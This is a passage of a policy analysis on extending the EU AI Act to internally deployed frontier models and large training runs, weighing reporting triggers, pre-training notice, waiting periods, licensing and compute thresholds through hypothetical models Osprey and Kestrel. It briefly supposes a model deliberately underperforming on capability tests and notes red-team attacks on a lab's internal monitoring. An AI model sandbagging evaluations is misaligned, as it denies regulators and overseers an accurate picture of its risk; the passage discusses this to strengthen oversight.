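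From New York's registration, the regulator also learns which companies to watch but not which models they have. The EU's notification duty is better here because it applies to each model. If legislators clearly extended it to unreleased models, the AI Office would know that Osprey exists.

### Three triggers tested on one model

Suppose the EU adds a reporting duty to the Act, and Larkfield's Dublin engineers start using Osprey, a model the company trained with 10^26 FLOP, on 1 February. Every night Larkfield fine-tunes Osprey on its own code, using another 10^23 FLOP. In the sixth week, Larkfield lets the coding agent built on Osprey launch training runs.

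A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Osprey a tenth of the way through its original training, before any engineer could use it. Compute is therefore a good way to identify the models that matter, and Kwon and Casper consider mechanical thresholds easier to verify than judgements about use. But Osprey crosses the threshold only once. Ninety nights of fine-tuning add 9 × 10^24 FLOP, an increase of 9%. If the clause required a new report whenever compute doubled, the next report would be due after 1,000 nights. Permission to launch training runs may be the most dangerous change of all, but granting it adds no compute and so would not trigger a report.

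As an alternative, Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute, the computation used to run a model. Such a limit would reflect how much Larkfield's staff use Osprey, but it would not distinguish an agent that tidies up documentation from one that rewrites the security software.

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the risk. Suppose the clause requires a report when a model can complete half of a standard set of AI research tasks. Osprey completes 40% on 1 February and improves by two percentage points a week, so it reaches the threshold after five weeks. If Larkfield tests Osprey only every 13 weeks, the company will have used it above the threshold for eight weeks by the next test, when it scores 66%. More frequent tests would shorten the delay, but they cost money, and a model may deliberately underperform.

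Each night's version of Osprey is only about 0.3 points better than the previous one, so Larkfield could always call the gain immaterial. The clause would therefore have to require a comparison with the last version that Larkfield reported to the AI Office. It should also require Larkfield to test Osprey with the tools and permissions that staff give it, since these can make the model more capable without further training.

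When a trigger based on "extensive" internal use would apply depends on how use is measured. Suppose 15 people try Osprey in February, 400 engineers use it by March, and in April three researchers let it change the training pipeline without checking each change. Extensive use begins in March if measured by number of users, but it may begin in April if measured by reliance on the model's work, because those three researchers create the greatest risk. Kwon and Casper list duration, volume of use, integration and reliance on outputs as possible measures, and the American laws do not specify which to use.

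An EU clause could avoid the word "extensively". In both American laws, that word limits only the review of safeguards, while the duty to assess and summarise risk applies to internal use in general. The AI Act already has a similar concept, "own use", and a first report could be due when own use begins. Larkfield and the AI Office might still disagree by a few days in February about when that was, but this would matter less than a dispute over whether the duty applies at all.

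Updates need a different trigger. Delaney and colleagues would have developers ask whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything they have released, and whether a change has undermined the existing safety case. Osprey is more capable than Heron and has no safety case yet, so Larkfield would have to submit a full report. Permission to launch training runs gives Osprey more opportunity to cause harm, so Larkfield would have to submit an update within 14 days. A quarterly report would cover the gains from nightly fine-tuning if no earlier report had.

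This is the most workable scheme proposed, but it has two weaknesses. A company that has already released a risky model could report less about an internal one, because the guide compares the two. The company also decides for itself whether its safety case still holds, and Kwon and Casper criticise the Code for allowing the same discretion.

Legislators could reduce that discretion by listing changes that always require an update, such as new access to model weights, security controls or the training pipeline. New access is easier to date than a gradual gain in capability, because someone has to grant the permission and the company's logs can show when. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose that companies report new privileged uses even when the previous safety case covers them. They accept that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports.

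### What else an EU clause would have to settle

The shortest amendment would extend the definition of "putting into service" in Article 3(11) to models, and change Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(3) to match. Larkfield would then become Osprey's provider when its Dublin office started using the model, and the AI Office would no longer need to rely on Recital 97. But the amendment would not cover Osprey if only staff in California used the model.

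Legislators could close that gap by attaching the duty to the company. Any provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market would have to report on its other models of that size, wherever its staff use them. The American laws also place their duties on developers, though New York's law, according to IRMI, applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". An EU duty on existing providers would cover Larkfield's California laboratory, but not a foreign developer that sells nothing in the EU.

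The clause would also have to deal with the research exemptions, or Larkfield could describe Osprey as a research model and report nothing. Kwon and Casper suggest a test that ignores how a company labels its project. Duties could begin when an organisation relies on a system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Osprey would meet this test even if Larkfield's research department owned it. However, a regulator outside the company cannot easily see whether any of these conditions is met.

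The proposals also differ on whether the developer must report before it acts. Stix and colleagues would require the safety case before internal use, while Delaney and colleagues would allow an update up to 14 days after the previous safety case stops holding. A quarterly summary could arrive almost three months after the event.

The US government has reportedly considered a stricter approach. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a 30-day review during which submitted models would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access. Such a standstill could prevent harm during the review, whereas a report only describes the risk. It would suit the first internal use of a new model better than later updates. If Larkfield had to wait 30 days after every nightly change to Osprey, its engineers could hardly use the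 model.

Legislators would also have to decide how much information the AI Office receives. Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's summaries by adding evaluation data and details of the methods, so the regulator can judge the developer's conclusions. The Office would need secure systems and expert staff, and developers have legitimate trade secrets to protect. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle such confidential material.

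### Whether anyone could verify the reports

All these reports would depend on self-reporting by developers. Neither American law gives the regulator an independent way to check a summary, and a developer could understate the risks of a model that no outsider has seen. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own proposal, but answer that companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later use the written record against them. That answer is less convincing for internal models than for released ones, since a false statement about an internal model may never be discovered.

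Assessors who work inside a company offer a better check than the company's own reports. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR used this access for the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. In separate work, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have disclosed in a report.

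Such access has so far depended on the companies' consent. A law could make it compulsory, as in the US nuclear industry, where the regulator has inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The AI Office can already evaluate the models the Act covers. To evaluate unreleased models, it would need a clear legal basis, a way to learn that they exist, and enough qualified staff.

Employees can reveal what a company does not disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations. Its protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who only uses the model. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. They think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about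 violations, but these insiders must recognise the problem and accept a risk to their careers. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. An employee worried about an unreleased model cannot be sure the Act has been infringed, and an express duty on internal use would remove much of that doubt.

Some companies have also introduced reviews that a model must pass before wider internal use. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests, which look for behaviour contrary to its intentions, before it gave staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use. Such a review produces a dated decision and a record of the evidence behind it, which an assessor or the AI Office could later inspect, although the review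 itself is not independent. It also gives internal deployment a clear starting point, which it otherwise lacks. Larkfield could pass a review on 1 February and have a very different model by May, so the law would need to require a new review after major changes.

These checks will work only if developers face consequences for ignoring them. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that scale with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on external deployment until the developer complies with the rules on internal use. A ban would put pressure on Larkfield, which wants to sell Heron's successor in the EU, but not on a developer that plans to use all its models only internally.

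## Proposals to require notification or a licence before training

A duty on internal deployment takes effect only once staff have a model to use. Other proposals would involve the regulator before the training run begins. The mildest would require developers to notify the regulator, and the strictest would require them to get a licence to train the model. Article 52 of the AI Act already requires a notice, but it does not tie the deadline to the start of training.

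### What Article 52 requires

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The provider must do this without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* marks no changes by the Digital Omnibus.

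Providers may have to notify before a model crosses the compute threshold, because the duty also applies once they know that it will. Recital 112, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112*, explains that developers allocate computing resources in advance and so can know this "before the training is completed". The recital does not claim that they know before training starts, but the European Commission's guidelines go that far. Because providers plan the large pre-training run in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before starting the run and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise says that the duty arises "when developing a model with systemic risk".

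This reading is sensible, since a company that books thousands of processors for weeks would have a rough idea of the total compute. But Article 52 itself doesn't require an estimate, and a company that avoided making one could argue that it did not yet know the total.

The European Commission accepts two main ways of estimating compute. A provider can work from the model's design, using the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D applied to Heron, or from its hardware, using C = N × L × H × U. Here N is the number of processors, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each processor and U the average share of that speed it reaches. Estimates should be accurate to within 30%, so the true total for a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be just above the threshold. Providers whose estimates are below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

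In a short notice, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure. A provider has reason to add more only if it wants to avoid classification, in which case the Commission expects actual or forecast test results. Promising strong safeguards does not help, because the Commission holds that a well-guarded model still presents systemic risk.

The notice has three gaps as a means of overseeing training. One is that it may not cover models that a developer never intends to release in the EU, because Article 52 applies to the "relevant provider" and the developer of an unreleased model may not be one. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, but that it would assess incidents case by case.

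The notice also contains no description of safety measures, and the Commission has no express power to stop the run. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to models already on the market. Mitigation could in principle include pausing a run, but the Commission may request it only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and there is no model to evaluate before the run begins.

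### Deadlines on a 46-day run

Suppose Larkfield plans another model, Kestrel, with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Training will take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's cluster performs 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, roughly what 24,000 Nvidia H100 processors achieve at half their peak speed. The run therefore lasts 4 × 10^6 seconds, or about 46 days, and passes 10^25 FLOP on day 10.

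| Rule | What starts the clock | Latest day for the notice | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52, if Larkfield knows only when Kestrel crosses the threshold | Crossing 10^25 FLOP on day 10 | Day 24 | About 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the run |
| Article 52 on the Commission's reading, with an estimate made as the run starts | The estimate, on day 0 | Day 14 | About 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 30% of the run |
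| Article 52 on the Commission's reading, with an estimate made two weeks earlier | The estimate, 14 days before the run | Day 0 | None |
| A rule requiring 30 days' notice | The planned start, counting backwards | 30 days before the run | None |

So even on the Commission's reading, a notice can arrive four days after Kestrel crosses the threshold and still be on time. The words "without delay" should shorten that interval, but Larkfield could argue about how much, and it also decides when to make its estimate.

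The Code of Practice would not help much if Kestrel were Larkfield's first model of this size. After a notice on day 14, Larkfield would have until day 42 to adopt its Framework, and the AI Office might not receive a copy until about day 49, by which time the run would be over.

A rule requiring notification before training would remove the dispute about what Larkfield knew and when. With 30 days' notice, the AI Office would learn of Kestrel 44 days earlier than if it found out on day 14 of training. The rule would need to define when training starts, but the guidelines already define this as the start of the large pre-training run.

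### Earlier and fuller notice

The idea of regulating large training runs is older than the Act. In the 2023 negotiations (trilogues) between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, the Parliament wanted the future AI Office to issue guidelines on what qualifies as a "large training run". Bas (2023) pointed out in *RCG Position Paper* that such thresholds would matter most if they had regulatory consequences. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed one such consequence, a requirement for developers to notify the AI Office or a national regulator when they began a large run, and to disclose their compute and the results of capability evaluations. For Kestrel, that notice would be due on day 0.

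The most detailed later proposal comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recommend that developers submit information when they commit computing resources, again after training and again when the model is final. The first submission would include the cluster's size, the expected use of its capacity, the estimation method and a timetable with milestones.

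Erben and colleagues chose that moment by comparing what a developer knows at each stage of planning. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows the maximum compute it could use. One to three months before, it has a rough parameter count, and two to six weeks before, it runs scaling experiments, which are small runs that help predict a large one. It has a reliable estimate only when it commits resources, at which point most of the money is still unspent.

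The study's summary puts the commitment three to four weeks before training, but its detailed timetable puts it between a few days and two weeks before. Under Article 52's two-week limit, notice would be due at least two weeks before the run if the commitment came four weeks ahead, but could arrive as late as day 11 of the run if it came three days ahead. Legislators who want advance notice therefore cannot rely on the commitment date alone.

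The practical case for early notice is that regulators need time to prepare. If the AI Office takes four weeks to set up an evaluation and assign experts, it needs at least four weeks' notice to be ready when a model is finished. The burden on developers is small, because they need the same figures for their own planning.

Erben and colleagues concede that information provided before training has limited value for assessing risk. The AI Office would learn from the notice that Kestrel was planned, but not whether it would be dangerous.

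*Advanced AI technical state of play*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a wider scheme, in which the EU would negotiate a multilateral system for monitoring planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It could start as an agreement between the EU and the United States, with each government monitoring its own territory and sharing high-level information. This could help the EU learn of foreign runs that its own law does not cover, although Kestrel would fall below the threshold.

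### A safety plan with the notice

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report ongoing or planned training above 10^26 FLOP and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In the EU debate, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to disclose their evaluation and testing plans to a regulator. Bas wanted risk assessment to begin at the design stage. He also favoured evaluations during training, because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly once a model passes a certain size. After a bad result, the developer could stop training or delete the weights before they leaked. But he thought these evaluations would be harder to enforce, and asked the EU only to promote them as good practice.

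A plan is most useful before the run because some decisions are hard to make later. Larkfield must secure its cluster before Kestrel's weights exist, since a thief could copy them as soon as the first version is saved. It would also be easier for Larkfield to commit to a stopping rule before paying for 46 days of computing than on day 40.

Requiring notification or a licence before training is difficult because nobody can describe the risks of a model that does not yet exist. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a paper for the 2023 trilogues, Google made the related argument that the law should not prescribe testing methods because the field had no settled standards for testing. Google also argued that companies should disclose their policies and practices but not the specific risks, to protect trade secrets and security.

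These objections are weaker against a conditional plan. Larkfield can promise to test Kestrel at 10^25 FLOP, and to pause if the score exceeds a stated limit, without knowing in advance how good Kestrel will be at hacking. Signatories of the Code already set such triggers for themselves, so the main change would be sending the triggers to the AI Office before the run.

A regulator could also test whether the developer understands its own models. Erben and colleagues mention "prediction evaluations", in which a developer uses early results to forecast how the full model will perform. If Larkfield predicted that Kestrel would score 40% on a hacking test and it scored 70%, the AI Office would have reason to doubt Larkfield's other forecasts. It could then demand more safeguards for the next run.

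### A waiting period

If a developer submits its plan the day before training, the regulator has no time to respond. A waiting period would bar the developer from starting for a fixed time after notifying the regulator, and would then end automatically.

There appears to be no developed proposal to add such a period for training runs to EU law. The 30-day review that the US government reportedly considered would apply to models already trained. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a one-time, six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, rather than a standing procedure.

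Under Article 93, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk. If legislators adapted this procedure to planned models, the AI Office could use the time before training to negotiate stopping points or better security with a developer, while both were still easy to add.

The effect of the waiting period on Larkfield would depend on when it filed. If it waited until the cluster was ready, 24,000 processors could stand idle for 30 days, or about 17 million processor-hours. If it filed during its scaling experiments, other work could continue during the waiting period, but the design might still change. The rule would then have to specify which changes restart the waiting period. It could, for example, exempt changes of less than 30% in estimated compute.

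A more basic problem is that Larkfield can begin the run on day 30 even if the AI Office still has serious concerns, unless the Office has the power to prohibit it. Giving the Office that power would make the waiting period close to a licensing system.

### Licences for runs and for developers

A licensing law forbids an activity until a regulator authorises it. Proposals to license AI development were prominent in 2023, mainly in the United States. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In July Markus Anderljung and others published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licensing. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed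 a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, but Congress did not enact it.

Little of this carried over into the trilogues. Bas drew on Anderljung and others for the definition of a frontier model and for the need to standardise evaluations, but he did not ask for a licence. The Ada Lovelace Institute came closer to doing so. It wanted independent assessors to check models before release, with the burden of proof on the developer, and compared advanced models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States. This would have controlled the sale of models but left companies free to train them.

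Licensing of training has gained no visible support in the EU since then, and there appears to be no developed proposal from 2025 or 2026 to license training runs or AI developers under EU law. Erben and colleagues and CFG call for notification and monitoring but not licensing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex in September 2026 that developers may need to mitigate risks before a formal launch, because risk "materializes with technological availability". He thought the Act would need an update if its research exemption proved so broad that the Act did not cover models that escape from tests. He did not propose a licence.

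The argument for licensing each training run is that some harms cannot be undone. For example, withdrawing a model from the market does not undo the theft of its weights. A licence requirement would let the AI Office refuse a run before the weights existed. The developer would have to show that its precautions were good enough, whereas if it only had to notify the AI Office, the office would have to find the faults itself.

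But it is unclear what the AI Office would base its decision on. A medicines regulator can examine the results of clinical trials, while Kestrel has no results before day 0. The Office would have to judge forecasts, security plans and Larkfield's past conduct, without an agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. It might also refuse too often, since people would blame it for approving a harmful run but would rarely notice the benefits lost when it blocked one.

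A staged licence would reduce this problem. Larkfield could train Kestrel up to 10^25 FLOP, submit its test results on day 10 and continue only with permission. The AI Office would then have a real model to assess. However, the cluster would be partly idle during the review, and an early version might not show what the finished model could do.

Individual decisions would also require a short list of models. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because it now captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On that basis, neither Kestrel nor Heron would need a licence. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a full amendment of the law. However, MLex reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests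 from experts and EU governments.

Licensing the developer would avoid a separate decision on every training run. The regulator would examine a company's security, staff and procedures, and then supervise it much as a financial regulator supervises a bank. This would suit companies that train continuously, because they would have no distinct runs to license. Erben and colleagues describe a possible future in which developers keep updating a model in this way, so that compute accumulates with no clear starting date.

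Newcomers would bear most of the burden. Larkfield could spread the cost of compliance over several models, while a start-up would need approval before training its first. Established companies might even welcome strict conditions that kept competitors out. Another objection is that a company's good record is weak evidence about the safety of a run unlike any it has attempted before.

The EU could not directly stop a training run in California with either kind of licence, but it could bar models trained without one from its market. There is also a legal question about whether the EU may require authorisation for research at all.

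### Whether compute predicts risk

Most of these proposals use compute to decide which training runs to cover, and their critics consider it a poor guide. Google argued in its 2023 paper that two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ greatly in safety if one developer had checked its data and tested its model carefully and the other had not. Better algorithms also let small models match larger ones. Google preferred to test what models can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

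Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object that a simple numerical threshold diverts attention from whether a model is dangerous. Companies and regulators focus on whether the model crosses the threshold, and some companies may try to stay just below it. They suggest that the number of users would be easier to measure and harder to manipulate. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to AI models, were among the project's supporters, though the views in the paper are the authors' own.

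Neither test results nor user numbers are available before training. Testing requires a finished model, and a model has no users until someone deploys it, as Google pointed out in rejecting user numbers. Compute is one of the few relevant facts that a developer knows in advance. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and that companies cannot easily reduce their compute without losing capability. The Act's rules on rebuttal and designation also allow for errors in both directions.

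The compute measure needs to be more accurate when it triggers heavier requirements. If it wrongly singles out a harmless model, a notification rule only makes the developer file a few pages of paperwork, but a waiting period could delay training by weeks and a refused licence could prevent it. The critics' argument is therefore weak against notification and much stronger against licensing based on compute alone. A licensing authority would also need forecasts of capability.

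Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or tenfold in about a year and a half. A regulator that wants to cover only the leading models must therefore keep raising the threshold. But developers get more capability from the same compute each year, so a regulator that wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability must keep lowering it. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, but legislators would first have to choose between these aims.

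### Training that escapes the count

A capable model can stay below the threshold through distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. Suppose a second company uses Kestrel to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the company must add the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data it discards, but not the compute used to train Kestrel. If Kestrel generated one trillion of the tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over half the threshold.

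The smaller model may have many of Kestrel's abilities, and Meyers and colleagues think it would probably inherit the risks too. If Larkfield had itself distilled Kestrel, the Commission would treat the result as part of Kestrel's lifecycle, but it does not apply that principle to other companies.

Other companies can also train an existing model further. Meyers and colleagues note that, under the Commission's indicative test, such a company counts as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kestrel, a third is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it without meeting the test, although the same amount would trigger a notice for a model trained from scratch. To close this gap, Erben and colleagues would add the original training compute to the compute used later and require notice once the total seems reasonably certain to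 exceed the threshold.

Extra training by the original developer counts towards the threshold, but it can be added after the deadline for notice has passed. Suppose Larkfield plans a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The total, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold, but a rule that applied only at the start of pre-training would have required no notice. Article 52 handles this case better because its duty to notify continues after the run begins. A sound pre-training rule would therefore add an early deadline to Article 52 and keep the existing duty. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

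No way of counting training compute fully captures the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models can solve harder problems by working on each one for longer, which does not add to their training compute. Erben and colleagues accept that this weakens the link between training compute and capability. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

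Providers also have to report the figures honestly. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both a hardware-based and a design-based estimate, and that regulators compare these with their own estimates, based for example on a cluster's energy use. They would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which is a wide margin. If Larkfield reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for Kestrel and the AI Office calculated 4.8 × 10^25 from the electricity used, the gap would be only about fivefold, yet Larkfield would have stayed below the threshold on paper.

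Undeclared runs are even harder to detect. Cloud companies could identify customers that buy large amounts of compute, and regulators could keep a register of large clusters or investigate models that perform too well for their reported compute. CFG proposes that governments track clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, but this would exclude Larkfield's, which peaks at about 2.4 × 10^19. Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the Act authorises regulators to obtain data from cloud companies, and they expect most methods to require international cooperation. A licensing system would depend on detection more than a notification system would, because a company that expects a refusal has a stronger reason to hide its run.

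## The case against new obligations

Two groups argue against adding duties for training and internal use, at least for now, for different reasons. Technology companies and some academics think the EU already regulates digital products too heavily and should cut its rules. Several AI safety organisations want the Commission to use the AI Act's existing powers in full before anyone extends them.

### The argument for cutting the rules

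Meta (2026) sets out the deregulatory position at length in its response to the digital fitness check, the Commission's review of all EU digital law. The company wants the EU to stop proposing digital laws until it has reformed the existing ones, and to pause the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act. It also asks legislators to reconsider the chapter on general-purpose models, which contains Articles 53 and 55.

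Meta objects mainly on principle. The Act originally regulated high-risk uses of AI. Legislators added the rules on models late, and Meta calls them a "misguided departure" from the original approach. It argues that they regulate the technology itself and fail to distinguish developing a model from deploying it. Meta would have the Act cover high-risk applications and leave the underlying models to existing law, such as data protection and copyright. A duty on training or internal use would extend the regulation of models that Meta already opposes.

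But Meta's alternative would leave most internal deployment almost unregulated, because few internal uses are high-risk. Larkfield would have very few obligations for the coding agent it built on Osprey, even if the agent could launch training runs.

Meta has a stronger argument when it criticises the evidence behind the Act. The Commission finished its impact assessment in 2021, eighteen months before the launch of ChatGPT, so its cost estimates predate the models now in dispute. That is a good reason to assess the costs of an amendment properly, but it does not show that they would be too high.

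The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also thinks the Act regulates too much. She calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly give companies more time. She objects to the demands on high-risk systems, so her argument has little bearing on frontier models.

The trade association CCIA Europe makes eight recommendations in its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), none of them about training runs or internal use. It argues that a system's risk depends on "its nature and use cases during deployment" and not on the size of its provider, so all companies should receive the relief that smaller ones do. The same principle would count against duties that begin before deployment, though less clearly against duties on internal use, which is also a form of deployment.

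### Research freedom and trade secrets

The most detailed complaint about the research exemptions comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations, but its discussion of the exemptions relies mainly on legal analysis. Researchers routinely post their models on platforms such as Hugging Face, which might count as making them available on the market even when nobody pays. It is therefore unclear whether Article 2(6) still exempts these models. Hacker and colleagues call this the "publishing paradox" and suggest clarifying that the exemption covers publication purely for research.

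Their concern is a model that a researcher releases publicly, whereas the dispute over internal deployment is about models that a company uses only internally, so legislators could adopt the clarification and a duty on internal use in the same amendment. A compute threshold would also spare most academics, since reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about ten days on Larkfield's cluster of 24,000 processors. The word "purely" would need to keep its strict meaning, or Larkfield could describe a commercial model as research.

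By simplification, Hacker and colleagues mean clearer rules with less overlap, not general cuts. They also propose a new duty, enforceable by the AI Office, that would require model providers to help companies that build high-risk systems on their models, for example by disclosing known failures.

Google's 2023 paper used trade secrets as an argument against disclosing specific risks. Meta's chapter on the AI Act and CCIA Europe's paper do not mention them. The argument is stronger for unreleased models, because competitors could learn from a notice about a planned training run when to expect a new product. The Act already requires the Commission to keep such information confidential, but companies may still worry about leaks.

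Hacker and colleagues suggest that, in disputes over who is liable for a modified model, the provider could demonstrate its model to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. An assessor could inspect Osprey at Larkfield's premises under a similar agreement and send only conclusions to the AI Office. This would protect technical details, but Larkfield would still have to disclose that Osprey exists.

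### Costs and duplicated reporting

CCIA Europe complains that companies must assess and report the same things under several laws. It cites separate impact assessments under data protection law and the AI Act, and overlapping cybersecurity rules. It proposes a single platform that would forward each incident report to every relevant authority. CCIA Europe's paper gives no figures for the cost of duplication, and its examples do not concern frontier training.

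If Osprey broke into a customer's server and copied personal data, Larkfield might still have to report it to a data protection authority within 72 hours, to the AI Office by a separate deadline, and to the Californian authorities. A shared platform would reduce the work of an additional reporting duty, as would the single report that Delaney and colleagues designed for the EU and the two American states.

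Meta cites the Commission's estimate that setting up a quality management system could cost up to €330,000 for each high-risk product. It also warns that if an application cost €50 to make and €500 to bring into line with the rules, the cost of compliance would decide whether it gets built. That is a reasonable worry about small applications, but compliance would probably be a much smaller share of the cost of a frontier model.

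Kestrel, the model that Larkfield plans to train for 46 days, would use about 27 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the computing would cost €53 million, and a report costing €330,000 would add about 0.6% to that. Leaving the processors idle for 30 days while Larkfield waited for a regulator would cost about €35 million. Cost is therefore a weak argument against notification and reporting, but a strong one against a waiting period or a slow licence.

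### Delayed products and relocation

Much of Meta's evidence concerns products that reached Europe late. Its own AI assistant arrived nearly 18 months late, in March 2025, with text functions only. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached EU users almost three months after its first launch, and Spotify offered its AI DJ in North America six months before Sweden, its home market.

These delays are weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act's rules for models. Meta blames several of them on data protection or competition law, and most came before August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies may have held products back in anticipation of those duties, but Meta does not separate the effect of the AI Act from that of other laws.

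One of its examples does concern training. In 2024 Meta announced it would train AI on some users' public data. After objections from the privacy group NOYB and the Irish data protection authority, the matter went to the European Data Protection Board. Meta says the board eventually approved the legal mechanism Meta had first proposed, and that Europeans lost a year in the process. Although this review was under data protection law and the account is Meta's own, it is useful evidence against an open-ended review before training, because a regulator can delay a project for months and then accept it. A waiting period that ended automatically would limit that risk.

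The evidence on relocation is weaker. Meta cites a finding that about 30% of EU unicorns, private companies worth over a billion dollars, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, before the Act existed. It also cites Bird, a Dutch communications company whose chief executive blamed the AI Act and employment law for its departure in 2025. A survey found that founders who consider European regulation restrictive are more likely to relocate. Meta calls this a "direct causal link", but founders who already want to leave may also judge the rules more harshly.

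Frontier training is already concentrated outside Europe. According to Meta, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters in mid-2025, and Europe had 5%. Regulation is only one possible reason for this concentration. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), European entrepreneurs and scientists put simplification first among five priorities, but the other four concern scaling companies, investment, institutions for talent, and strategy.

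Under the present Act, a company gains little by moving its training abroad, because the duties apply to any model it sells in the EU. An extension that covered only use by staff in the EU could change this. Larkfield could avoid the new duties by keeping Osprey from its Dublin office, but Mistral, a French developer, could hardly keep its models from its staff in Paris. Applying the duties to a company wherever its staff work would avoid most of this disadvantage to European developers.

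Rules that begin at release give developers a reason to keep models internal. A duty that applied whether or not a model was released would remove that reason, but it might persuade some companies to leave the EU market. In the examples from Meta, however, the company more often delayed or reduced a launch than withdrew completely.

### The argument for enforcing the present law first

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain start from the opposite concern in their November 2026 open letter to the European Council. They say that AI has become more dangerous and that the EU is not using the law it has. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other researchers.

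According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with the Act's full range of measures, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. They call for independent checks because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They argue that these steps would benefit European companies, whereas Meta expects enforcement to hold Europe back. Finally, they ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed.

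None of this would need new duties for developers. Uuk's summary contains no call to amend the Act and no objection to doing so. There are good reasons to put enforcement first. It is hard to know which powers the AI Office lacks until it has used the ones it has. An amendment would also give those who want to weaken the Act a chance to do so, and the civil society organisations that Hacker and colleagues interviewed warned against reopening it. Meta's request to reconsider the whole chapter on models suggests the concern is realistic.

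### What the Commission has done since August 2026

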